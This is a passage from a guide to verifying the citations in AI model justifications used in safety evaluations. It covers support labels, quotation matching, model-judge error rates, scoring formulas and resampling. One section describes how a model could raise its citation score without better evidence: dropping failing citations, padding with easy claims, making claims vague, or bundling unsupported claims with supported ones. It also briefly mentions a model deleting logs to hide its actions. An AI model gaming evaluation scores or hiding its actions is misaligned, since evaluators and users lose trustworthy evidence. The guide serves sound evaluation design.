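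If there are too many citations to review at once, a rater can again start with those attached to decisive claims. Running the same request more than once can help to order the rest. In Naser's tests, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real publication, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. The models had no web search, and a real but obscure source may appear only once, so raters can use repetition to decide where to look first, but not as a replacement for the search.

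## Checking that the source is relevant and supports the claim

Source E in the fever-medicine justification would pass an existence check, but only a rater who reads it will discover that it doesn't give the dose limit.

### The rater's procedure

For each citation, the rater can follow these steps:

1. Open the source and save a copy, because web pages change.
2. Find the passage closest to the claim. Search for the claim's numbers, names and main terms, then for synonyms, and then read the part of the source where the information ought to be.
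3. Copy the passage into the record with its page or heading. If nothing comes close, record the search terms and the parts read.
4. Compare the passage with every part of the claim and choose one of the five labels below.
5. Record separately whether the source is relevant.

The table uses an invented claim that a 20 kg child can take up to 300 mg per dose, at most four times a day.

| Label | When to choose it | What the rater finds in the source |
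|---|---|---|
| Full support | The passage backs every part of the claim | Both limits, for a child of this weight |
| Partial support | It backs only some parts | The limit per dose, but no number of doses per day |
| No support | The rater has looked properly and nothing backs the claim | General advice about fever, with no doses |
| Contradiction | The passage conflicts with the claim | A limit of 200 mg per dose for this weight |
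| Cannot tell | The rater can't read enough of the source to decide | A dosing table behind a paywall |

A rater who runs out of time halfway through a cited 90-page guideline should choose "cannot tell", so that the model isn't marked down for the rater's lack of time. If the source supports only part of the claim, the rater should note which part it doesn't support, because the conclusion may depend on that part.

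A source can support one part of a claim and contradict another. In their study of medical answers, Zhang and colleagues instructed their model judge to choose "contradicted" whenever the evidence conflicted with any part of the claim. This rule is sensible for human raters too. If a claim has several citations, the rater should judge each one alone and then all of them together, since two sources may each support half of the claim.

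### A relevant source that contradicts the claim

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows why relevance needs its own question. The claim is that the Taylor series, a tool from calculus, is "a finite sum of terms used to approximate functions near a point", and the citation leads to an online calculus textbook.

The textbook covers Taylor series, so the source is relevant. But it defines the series as an infinite sum, while the claim describes a finite one, so the support label is "contradiction". A rater who skimmed the page could miss this because the name and purpose match the claim. Someone who half remembers the subject might also confuse the series with a Taylor polynomial, which is finite. Copying out the definition makes the error obvious.

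Leung and colleagues told their judges to assess relevance by whether the source was on the same topic and whether it provided supporting information. The second criterion overlaps with the support check. Six models produced the first version of the study's reference labels, and they disagreed on 263 relevance decisions but only 115 support decisions. They most often disagreed about sources that were on topic but didn't match the facts in the claim. A clearer question for raters would be "Is this source about the same subject as the claim, even if it disagrees with the claim?"

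### Common misattributions

Many misattributed citations lead to a passage that resembles the claim. The examples here are invented.

| Fault | The source | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | Side effects are uncommon | Fewer than 1% of children have side effects |
| Raised strength | Doctors may consider a lower dose | Doctors should give a lower dose |
| Dropped condition | A child with no liver disease can take 300 mg | Any child can take 300 mg |
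| Correlation reported as cause | Children who took the medicine slept longer | The medicine makes children sleep longer |
| Second-hand finding | A leaflet mentions the result of a trial | The trial's result, citing only the leaflet |

Zhang and colleagues measured how common the first four faults were when models had to support medical claims with short quotations. Across 14 models, the quotations didn't fully support 3,145 claims. In 87% of these, the model added something that the quotation didn't mention. It made a statement stronger in 9%, widened the group of patients in 4% and presented an association as a cause in only 0.4%. The sources were clinical guidelines, which consist largely of recommendations, so models that cite research papers would probably confuse correlation and cause more often.

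When a cited source reports a finding second-hand, such as a leaflet describing a trial, the rater should note this separately in the record. The leaflet may fully support the claim as worded and still misreport the trial, so the rater should read the original trial report if the claim is decisive.

### Matching a quotation and judging it

Some models give an exact quotation with each citation, so the rater doesn't have to search the source. Software can check that the quotation appears in the source, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

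In Zhang's study, models answered 222 questions using sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They had to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. Software then accepted a quotation if it met one of three conditions:

- It matched the section character for character.
- It matched after the software ignored differences in capitals, spacing, dashes, reference numbers and similar formatting.
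- It contained an ellipsis, and at least two fragments of ten characters or more appeared in the section in the same order.

A model judge then read each claim with its matching quotations and decided whether the quotations fully supported it. The last column also counts claims whose missing support the judge found elsewhere in the guideline sections the model had received.

| Model | Quotations that matched | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims fully supported by quotations | Claims fully supported after the wider search |
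|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 copied all 1,065 of its quotations correctly, but they fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one case, it wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation recommended telling her about low-dose aspirin for this purpose, but didn't mention the twelfth week.

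Most of these failures came from quotations that were too short. Across all the models, the judge searched for the missing support for 2,607 claims and found it for 2,453 (94%). That rate may be too high, because software confirmed only that the extra passages existed, and nobody independently checked that they supported the claims. The instructions were partly responsible for the short quotations, since they asked for a short passage. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supported every point, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0%.

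A quotation can match its source and still reverse the meaning. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The assistant did not at any point reveal the password." The quotation "The assistant … reveal the password" would pass the ellipsis rule. Software should therefore send any quotation with an ellipsis to a person, along with the full source sentence.

### Quotations from transcripts

The same division of work suits model judges that quote transcripts in safety evaluations, though Zhang's study didn't test this. Software can confirm that the quoted words are in the transcript, that they come from the message the judge cited and that the right speaker wrote them. It should also list every place where the words appear, because a short phrase may occur many times in a long transcript.

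The rater then has to read the surrounding messages. Suppose a judge quotes "I will delete the logs" as evidence that a model tried to hide its actions. The quotation could be accurate, but the model might have been repeating the user's request before refusing it, writing dialogue for a story or describing what an attacker would do. It might also have announced the deletion and not carried it out. The quotation supports a verdict about the model's intentions only if the model meant it as a plan. If the verdict is about what the model did, the rater has to check that the deletion followed.

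The rater should read at least the whole quoted message, the one before it and everything afterwards that concerns the same action. They should also note whether the quoted words come from the model's private reasoning, its reply or a document it had opened. The five support labels still apply, with the judge's statement as the claim and the transcript as the source.

### Good links, weak support

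Most long reports don't come with quotations, so the checker has to find the evidence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, automated this for reports from 14 models with web search. Their software split each report into sentences, attached the citations and downloaded the cited pages. It then checked three things:

- The link opened.
- The page was on the same topic as the sentence.
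- The page supported the facts in the sentence.

A model judge made the last two decisions, each with a yes or no. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Links that worked | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
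| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For all 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of sources were relevant, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of working links and the second-highest rate of relevant sources, yet the judge found that fewer than half of its citations supported their claims. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim, and support takes the most effort to check.

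Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but a true claim with the wrong source would also fail it. The judge gave a zero to contradictions, missing facts and cases where it was uncertain, so the results don't show how often sources contradicted the claims.

The size of the study is also unclear. The paper mentions 130 research questions, but some of its success rates, such as 16.7% and 83.3%, don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 130. All the published rates fit 30 questions per model. If each model was given 30, Pixtral Large, at 16.7%, produced only five reports with citations.

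### Does more searching reduce support?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. The rate of support fell as the limit rose.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average drop of about 42%, but the unit should be percentage points, since the figure averages a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Opus 4.6. Most of GPT-5.4's drop came at the two ends of the range, with less than nine points of it between 10 and 100 calls.

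Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts when they have too many sources to combine. This is plausible, but a model that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. They don't report how many citations they checked at each limit. A report written after two tool calls probably has few citations, so the high starting rates could depend on a small sample. The pattern is a good reason to check heavily researched reports carefully, but the exact size of the drop needs to be replicated with more models.

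### How many of the failures are real?

Two choices in this method could make supported claims look unsupported. Onweller and colleagues tested neither.

The judge received only the first 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of a source for the relevance check. The paper doesn't describe the same limit for the support check, but its pseudocode passes the same downloaded text to both. If the support check used the shortened text, it would miss any evidence after that point. The relevance check would usually still pass, because a document's opening tends to show its subject. Shortened sources could therefore produce the study's main pattern of high relevance and low support, even if the full sources supported the claims.

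Zhang's wider search shows that this kind of error can be large. Opus 5's rate of full support more than doubled when the judge could use more of the text. A 5,000-character limit would probably have a smaller effect, because Opus 5's quotations averaged only 176 characters.

The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence in the passage that had no citation of its own. If a paragraph has four factual sentences and its only citation, at the end, supports just the last one, the software would record three failures and one success, or 25% support. Zhang's nearest-sentence rule would give 100%.

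Some of those three failures are real only if the citation covers the whole paragraph rather than just the last sentence. How much the rule matters depends on how a model usually places its citations. When Zhang and colleagues let a citation reach back over five claims instead of one, the share of claims with a citation rose from about half to 86.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 99.8% to 100.0% for GPT-5.4. Those models were told to cite every claim, so they may place citations differently in ordinary reports. The figures also measure only whether claims had citations, not whether the sources supported them.

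A direct test would be to repeat the support check with the full sources and with the nearest-sentence rule, then have people check a random sample of the remaining failures. Until someone does this, the reported support rates are too uncertain to treat as the true rates, though they may still help compare models.

### Errors by the model judge

The judge can also create false failures. Leung and colleagues, from the same research group at the consulting firm PwC, tested eight judges on one long report covering 25 topics. They altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect or crediting the wrong person. This produced 624 claim-citation pairs. Six models labeled the pairs, and a human reviewer checked all the labels and decided the cases where the models disagreed.

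On support, Cohen's kappa between the judges and these reference labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences between judges could have been due to chance. On relevance, kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.64, and the inexpensive GPT-5 mini scored highest. Every judge was too strict about relevance, which is unsurprising given the overlap in the instructions.

The judges also made different kinds of mistakes when deciding whether a source supported a claim, as two of them illustrate. The counts below follow from the paper's error rates and accuracy scores.

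| Judge | Supported citations it rejected | Unsupported citations it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 of 115 (18%) | 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 of 115 (47%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

Leung and colleagues conclude that judges are mainly too strict, because the judges rejected about 86% to nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the alteration. That conclusion doesn't describe GPT-5.4 mini well, since it accepted 165 citations, 71 of them wrongly.

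These error rates show how much a judge can distort a published result. If s is the true share of supported citations, r the share of supported citations that the judge rejects and a the share of unsupported ones that it accepts, the measured share is:

measured share = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Solving for the true share gives:

s = (measured share − a) / (1 − r − a)

Onweller's measured rate of support for GPT-5.4 was 47.7%. The true rate would be about 50% if the judge made errors at the same rates as GPT-5.4 mini, and about 89% if it made them at the same rates as GPT-OSS-120B. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the error rates may be different for ordinary reports. But an evaluator who doesn't measure the judge's errors could publish a rate of support that is very far from the true one.

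The reference labels in the judge benchmark may also be too strict. Only 18.4% of the citations were labeled as supported, although Leung and colleagues had left about 40% of the claims unaltered. Unless the altered claims had far more citations, more than half of the unaltered claims' citations must have been labeled unsupported. The report may have contained many bad citations before the alterations, or the six models that produced the first labels may have rejected good ones. Two of those models were also among the eight judges, which could have raised their scores.

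### When people check the same claims

Hwang and colleagues found that a model judge can also be too lenient. In a follow-up, they gave the judge and 15 researchers in language processing and AI the same 80 claims to check. The researchers used excerpts from the cited sources and could call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it.

The researchers agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a single citation supported its claim. The judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements about full support, so the share of claims rated fully supported was about 22 percentage points higher for the judge than for the researchers.

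Unclear writing caused some of the disagreement. The researchers often found claims from Elicit, one of the report-writing systems, confusing, and excluding Elicit raised agreement to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two researchers agreed about the same claim, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from errors by the judge.

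Zhang's model judge had the opposite bias. Two of the study's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with it on 91% and 89% of the pairs, and with each other on 91%. Whenever either author disagreed with the judge, the judge had chosen the less favourable label. Its instructions probably contributed by telling it to give the claim less credit if it couldn't decide between two labels.

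Agreement may have been higher in Zhang's study because each short quotation contained all the evidence raters had to consider. The studies also differed in subject and labels, so the comparison can't prove this. It still supports recording the source passage closest to the claim in a safety evaluation, so that a second rater can judge the same evidence.

The choice of judge also affected Zhang's results. The quotations from Gemini 3.8 Flash fully supported 73.5% of its cited claims according to the main judge, but only 53.6% according to Grok 4.3. Model judges are not uniformly strict or lenient, so each evaluator has to compare its judge's decisions with people's on its own material. For decisive claims, a person should also read the passages that the judge accepted, because a wrongly accepted citation can lead to a false conclusion, while a wrongly rejected one usually only takes time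 to recheck.

### Hiding a citation and putting it back

A rater can also test citations by trying to work out where they belong. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) call this citation masking and recovery in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 explain why each of 100 claims from a political fact-checking dataset was true or false, citing numbered evidence.

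Annotators received each explanation with the citations to one piece of evidence removed. They read the explanation and the evidence, then picked every sentence that should cite that evidence. If the model had placed its citations well, the annotators' choices should match the original positions.

The F1 score combines the share of the annotators' choices that were correct with the share of the original positions that they found. Suppose the model cited the evidence only in sentence 2, and an annotator picks sentences 2 and 4. Half of the choices are correct, and the annotator has found every original position, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

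Xing and colleagues used 68 annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and assigned five to each claim. GPT-4's explanations scored highest, with an average F1 of 0.74 when GPT-4 selected the evidence itself and 0.63 when people selected it. The other two models scored between 0.49 and 0.53.

The researchers then used GPT-4 as the annotator to test every citation. By this measure, every citation was acceptable in 31% of GPT-4's explanations when people selected the evidence, compared with 9% when GPT-4 selected it. Part of this gap may arise because GPT-4 selected about five passages per claim and people selected about three, which gave the explanations based on GPT-4's selections more chances to fail. The models are old and the texts are short, so the method matters more here than the scores.

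Correct citations can get a low score if two passages contain the same fact, because an annotator could reasonably attach either one to the sentence. The score can also be high when a source doesn't support the claim. An annotator would easily match the calculus textbook to the sentence about the Taylor series, even though the textbook contradicts it. Masking is useful for finding misplaced citations, but it can't replace the support check.

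### Did the model rely on the source?

A source can fully support a claim even if the model didn't use it. Xing and colleagues saw models write from what they had learned in training instead of from the evidence they were given. A model could also reach an answer first and then look for a page that supports it.

Whether the model used the cited source to reach its conclusion matters when the justification is supposed to explain the model's reasoning. For instance, an evaluator might want to know whether a judge based its verdict on the transcript or on a guess about what kind of test it was grading. For some other purposes, it doesn't matter. If a justification cites a guideline to show that a dose is safe, and the guideline does give that dose as the limit, the evidence is equally good however the model found it.

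A model that starts with an answer may also cite the one source that agrees and leave out several that don't. The support check wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only the cited source. Onweller and colleagues describe the CiteEval benchmark (2025), which assesses citations against everything the model retrieved. If raters have a log of the model's searches, they can do something similar for decisive claims by looking for pages the model opened but didn't cite.

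The log also shows whether the model opened the cited page before writing the claim. If it didn't, it can't have relied on that page during the task, though it may have seen the text in training. Opening the page doesn't prove that the model used it.

An evaluator can test whether a model uses the source it cites by changing the source and running the task again. If the fever-medicine guideline gives a limit of 300 mg, the evaluator could change it to 200 mg in a copy and run the task several times. If the model's claim changes to match, the model probably uses the source. If the model keeps writing 300 mg and cites the altered page, it is taking the figure from somewhere other than the page it cites.

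## Turning the checks into a score

After the checks, the rater has a label for every citation. Comparing two models or setting a pass mark then requires turning these labels into a few numbers. Different formulas can give quite different scores for the same labels, and a justification can score well even if its conclusion has no support.

### Scoring the fever-medicine example

The four basic formulas are:

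- citation precision = supporting citations / all citations
- citation recall = fully supported claims / all claims
- fabrication rate = fabricated citations / all citations
- misattribution rate = misattributed citations / all citations

The fever-medicine justification has ten claims and ten citations. The citations to A, B, C, D, G, I and J support their claims, while those to E, F and H don't.

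| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, counted by citation | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| Precision, averaged over cited claims | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/8 = 5.5/8 | 0.69 |
| Recall over all claims | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Recall over cited claims | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| Fabrication rate | 1/10 (F) | 0.10 |
| Misattribution rate | 2/10 (E and H) | 0.20 |
| Share with wrong details | 1/10 (J) | 0.10 |

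The two precision figures differ because claims 7 and 8 have two citations each. Counting by citation gives those claims twice the weight of the others, while averaging over claims weights every cited claim equally.

Recall is higher over cited claims because that version leaves out claims 9 and 10, which have no citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a model judge to decide whether each uncited claim needs a source. A factual statement that needs one gets a recall of 0, and a summary or a reasoning step gets 1. Claims 9 and 10 are factual statements about medicine, so 0.60 is the fairer figure.

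Precision also needs a rule for sources that support a claim only in combination. *Wyvern* (2026) counts a citation if the claim's citations together support the claim, and the citation either supports it alone or can't be removed without losing that support. Two sources that each support half of a claim therefore both count. H still fails because G supports claim 7 without it.

The conclusion is unsupported because it depends on claim 5, and source E doesn't give the dose limit. None of the figures in the table shows this. If E supported claim 5 and D failed to support claim 4 instead, every figure would stay the same, but the dose limit would have a source.

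### How three benchmarks would score it

Hwang and colleagues list 17 benchmarks for systems that write scientific or research reports. Three of them show how much their scoring rules differ. Their designers wrote them to compare research tools, so using them to grade safety justifications goes beyond their original purpose.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring rule for ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that averages citation recall, citation precision, relevance and coverage. A claim gets 1 for recall if its citations fully support it and include at least one supporting quotation. It gets 0.5 if the judge has only a source's title to judge from, and 0 otherwise. A citation gets 1 for precision if it supports the claim at least partly, or 0.5 if it has no quotation. Precision is averaged over claims. Relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question,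 and coverage is the share of necessary points in the answer, with critical points counting double.

If the fever-medicine justification had a quotation for every supporting citation and perfect relevance and coverage, its total would be (0.60 + 0.69 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.82. Coverage can be perfect because it depends on whether the text makes a point, not on whether a source backs it. A good source for either claim 5 or claim 6 (the one about side effects) would raise the total to 0.88.

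Bragg and colleagues warn that these measures don't check whether a cited paper exists or contains the quotation. They discarded the quotations from systems without access to real literature, but an invented title can still earn half credit. If source F had a title that seemed to support claim 6, the total would rise from 0.82 to 0.85. Graders therefore have to check that each cited paper exists before they score the citations.

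*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu et al., 2025) uses two citation measures. A judge pairs each statement with the web page it cites, merges pairs that take the same fact from the same page, and decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of a report's pairs that are supported, averaged over all reports, and a report without citations gets 0. The number of effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per report. In a check on 100 pairs, the judge agreed with 96% of the human "support" labels and 92% of the "not support" labels.

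The fever-medicine justification would get 70% for accuracy and seven effective citations. The table shows some of the systems that Du and colleagues tested in 2025.

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 |
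| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Different systems do better on the two measures, so a reader needs both. The number of unsupported citations per report would also help. Gemini's figures imply roughly 25, against fewer than one for GPT-4o, and someone who has to act on the report may care more about that count than about the percentage.

Averaging accuracy over reports can also give a different score from pooling all their citations when some reports have more citations than others. If one report has 50 good citations out of 100 and another has five out of five, the average accuracy is 75%, but only 52% of all the citations are good.

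*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearch-ReportEval, which scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. The average support score is the mean of these values, and the strong support rate is the share of pairs with full support. The fever-medicine justification has an average support score of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40 and a strong support rate of 7/10 = 0.70.

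When justifications are ranked by average score, the −1 is no harsher a penalty than the 0 on the partial-credit scale of 1, 0.5 and 0 that *MAVIS* (2025) uses. Adding 1 to every score and halving the result converts the first scale to the second, so the ranking stays the same and an average of 0.40 becomes 0.70.

| System | Average support score | Strong support rate | Implied partial support | Implied no support |
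|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.55 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 0.49 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 56% | 30% | 14% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published scores, because the average support score equals the share of pairs with full support minus the share with no support. OpenAI has the most fully supported pairs and the most unsupported ones. Qwen has the highest average score because of its partially supported pairs, which are useful only if the supported part is the part the conclusion needs.

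Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they tuned the judge's instructions on Qwen's reports. After tuning, the judge's average support score for a report still differed from the experts' by 0.29 on average, so small score differences between individual reports mean little.

### Raising the score without better evidence

These weaknesses matter even if a model doesn't intend to cheat. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses its citation score as a training reward, and training can push a model towards anything that raises its reward. Here are three ways to raise the fever-medicine justification's score without finding a source for the dose limit.

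| Change | Precision | Recall over all claims | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7 |
| Remove the citations to E, F and H | 7/7 = 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7 |
| Add ten easy claims, each with a good source | 17/20 = 0.85 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 17 |
| Make claim 5 vague enough for E to support it | 8/10 = 0.80 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 8 |

Citing only the easy claims gives perfect precision. It would also give a perfect average support score in DeepResearch-ReportEval, which covers only claims with sources. It doesn't improve recall over all claims, which is a good reason to publish recall alongside precision. *DEEPRUBRIC* combines recall and precision for each claim with the harmonic mean, 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), so an uncited claim that needs a source gets 0 even though its precision counts as 1.

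A model can also get an unsupported claim past a citation check by putting it in the same sentence as a supported one. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, a citation counts as precise if its source supports at least one claim in the sentence. The sentence "This medicine is for children's fever, and the dose is within the limit (A)" would pass if A supports the first claim but doesn't give the dose limit. It would fail the benchmark's coverage measure, which requires support for every claim in the sentence.

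Adding safe citations raises every measure in the table and lowers the fabrication rate from 10% to 5%, even though the fabricated citation is still there. DeepResearch Bench removes repeats of a fact cited to the same page, but it wouldn't remove repeats cited to ten different pages.

More references don't necessarily mean better research either. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the references in model-written reports with those in expert surveys on the same topics. Gemini's reports had 32.4 references on average and OpenAI's had 9.9, but Gemini found 3.6% of the experts' references and OpenAI found 3.3%. The surveys cited 153 works on average, so both systems had to miss most of them.

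Vague claims have a similar effect. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could get more than 80% of their claims verified without conveying substantial knowledge. A biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would score 100%.

To fix this, CORE selects claims before checking them. If one claim follows from another, CORE keeps only one of the two. It chooses by weight, a measure of informativeness equal to −log P, where P is the probability that a claim is true given only obvious facts about the subject. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. CORE then subtracts a small amount from each weight, which removes claims that are almost certain given those facts.

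CORE would remove much of the padding, but an informative claim can still be irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, the advantage of an oral syringe over a kitchen spoon isn't obvious, but it doesn't affect whether 250 mg is safe. A specialist's list of expected evidence protects better against padding, if the evaluator counts how many items on the list the justification supports.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses a score of this kind. If the list has K items and the justification supports S of them, recall is S/K, and the final score combines recall with precision. A short justification with two good claims, both on a list of eight, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.40.

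Evaluators can also try to fool their own judge. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested whether adding phrases with no factual content, such as a claim that the summary agrees with the document, changed the scores. If adding such a phrase raises a justification's score, the judge is responding to something other than evidence.

### Average, or pass and fail?

An average is useful for comparing models because it uses all the labels and changes gradually as models improve. But good support for minor claims can offset missing support for a decisive one, so an average is the wrong score for deciding whether to trust a conclusion.

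*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal et al., 2025) proposes a stricter method. It scores each claim by multiplying the claim's own correctness by the average correctness of its subclaims, which are the details that support it. A claim therefore scores 0 if it is wrong or if all of its details are wrong. The strict version of the method gives the report its lowest claim score instead of the average, because users are unlikely to trust a claim if any part of its basis is wrong.

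For a safety justification, the minimum should cover only the decisive claims. Otherwise, a bad source for a minor claim about oral syringes could make the whole text fail. The optional weights that Java and colleagues allow don't solve this, because in the strict formula a minor claim with a weight of 0.1 scores at most 0.1 even when it is right. Less important claims therefore lower the minimum more.

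The fever-medicine justification fails under a pass-fail rule because claim 5 has no support. If two claims each support the conclusion independently, the rule should require only one of them to hold.

Pass-fail rules are very sensitive to grading errors. In judge tests by Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly rejected 18% of supported citations. At that rate, a justification with five decisive claims, each with one good citation, would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.82⁵) of failing if the errors were independent. Pass-fail rules also require people to agree on which claims are decisive. Still, a person can usually check every failure because there are few decisive claims, so it is better to grade the conclusion pass-fail and use averages for everything else.

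### Fabrications, wrong years and undecided citations

The simplest penalty is to count every faulty citation as a failure. The fever-medicine justification's precision would then fall to 6/10, because the citation to J has the wrong year. This rule avoids arguments about whether a badly garbled reference is fabricated or only has wrong details. But it gives a faulty citation no credit even when the source fully supports the claim.

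A heavier penalty for fabrication makes more sense. A rater can find J despite the wrong year, while nobody can find F. A fabricated source is also a reason to doubt the rest of the justification, since the model may have invented other things. One possible formula is:

score = (supporting citations − p × fabricated citations) / all citations

With p = 1, the example scores (7 − 1)/10 = 0.60, and with p = 2 it scores 0.50. We can't tell from the evidence which value is right, and readers who see only the total can't distinguish a fabrication penalty from ordinary missing support. Misattributed citations also leave claims unsupported, and they can be harder to notice than fabricated ones. It seems better to publish a count of each type of fault and to check all the remaining citations once a fabrication is confirmed. Developers who use the score in training need a value for p, and they should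 apply the penalty only to fabrications that a reliable check has confirmed.

Undecided citations also need a rule. If D were behind a paywall, the example would have six supporting citations, three failures and one unknown.

| Treatment of D | Precision |
|---|---|
| Exclude it | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Give it half credit | 6.5/10 = 0.65 |
| Count it as a failure | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Count it as a success | 7/10 = 0.70 |

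Excluding an unreadable source from the score is fair to the model, which doesn't control paywalls. But if nine of ten sources are unreadable and the tenth is good, the justification scores 100%, and training on this rule would encourage models to cite sources that graders can't open. Counting unreadable sources as failures avoids that, but it penalises justifications in fields whose best evidence is in subscription journals.

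ScholarQA-CS2 gives half credit when only a source's title is available, but this has little basis, since nobody knows whether half of such sources support their claims. An evaluator can instead publish the range from 0.60 to 0.70 and the number of undecided citations. If a decisive claim's only source couldn't be read during grading, the claim shouldn't pass until someone has read that source.

### One total or separate scores?

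A total score is convenient for ranking models, and it can predict people's preferences better than the individual measures do. Bragg and colleagues found that when experts clearly preferred one of two reports, the ScholarQA-CS2 total matched their preference 68.1% of the time, compared with 38.7% to 63.5% for the individual measures.

*ReportBench* scores cited and uncited statements separately. It checks whether cited statements match their sources, and has two models with web access cast six votes on whether uncited ones are true. For OpenAI's o3 with search tools, only 31.4% of cited statements matched their sources, but 82.2% of uncited statements were judged correct. An average of the two rates would hide whether a model needs better citations or better facts.

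Safety justifications need separate results for the conclusion, the reasoning and the sources, because each can fail alone. For the fever-medicine example, the record could look like this:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the conclusion right? | Unknown until a pharmacist checks the dose |
| Do the reasons lead to it? | Not without claim 5 |
| Decisive claims with full support | 0 of 1 |
| All claims with full support | 6 of 10 |
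| Citations that support their claims | 7 of 10 |
| Fabricated, misattributed, wrong details | 1, 2 and 1 of 10 |

If someone insists on a single result, it should be "conclusion not supported".

### How uncertain is the score?

A rater who checks all ten citations knows this justification's precision exactly, apart from labelling errors. Sampling adds uncertainty when the rater checks only some of the citations, or when an evaluator uses a set of justifications to estimate how a model will do on others.

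The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that the items are independent, but citations in one justification are not independent. A model that misreads a guideline may cite it wrongly ten times. Suppose an evaluator has 20 justifications with ten citations each. In 16 of them every citation is good, and in the other four every citation is bad. Precision is 160/200, or 0.80. Treating the citations as 200 independent items gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.86, which is much too narrow because there are only 20 independent results.

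The remedy is to resample whole justifications, a form of the method called bootstrapping:

1. Draw 20 justifications at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate precision for the draw.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example, this gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.95. If a model answered each question several times, the evaluator should keep all its answers to a question together when resampling. To compare two models on the same questions, the evaluator should resample the questions and calculate the difference between the models' scores each time.

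*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) used this method to measure how much a scoring rule matters. Its original rule credited only the quotations that annotators had listed, while an alternative also credited others that supported the same facts. Switching rules reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs among 65 systems. Resampling whole questions 2,000 times gave an interval of 8.5% to 14.8%. The test used long visual documents, so the percentage may differ for safety justifications, but it is large enough to justify trying more than one reasonable rule before naming a winner.

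Resampling doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Every resample contains the same bias, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the true score.

### What to publish with the score

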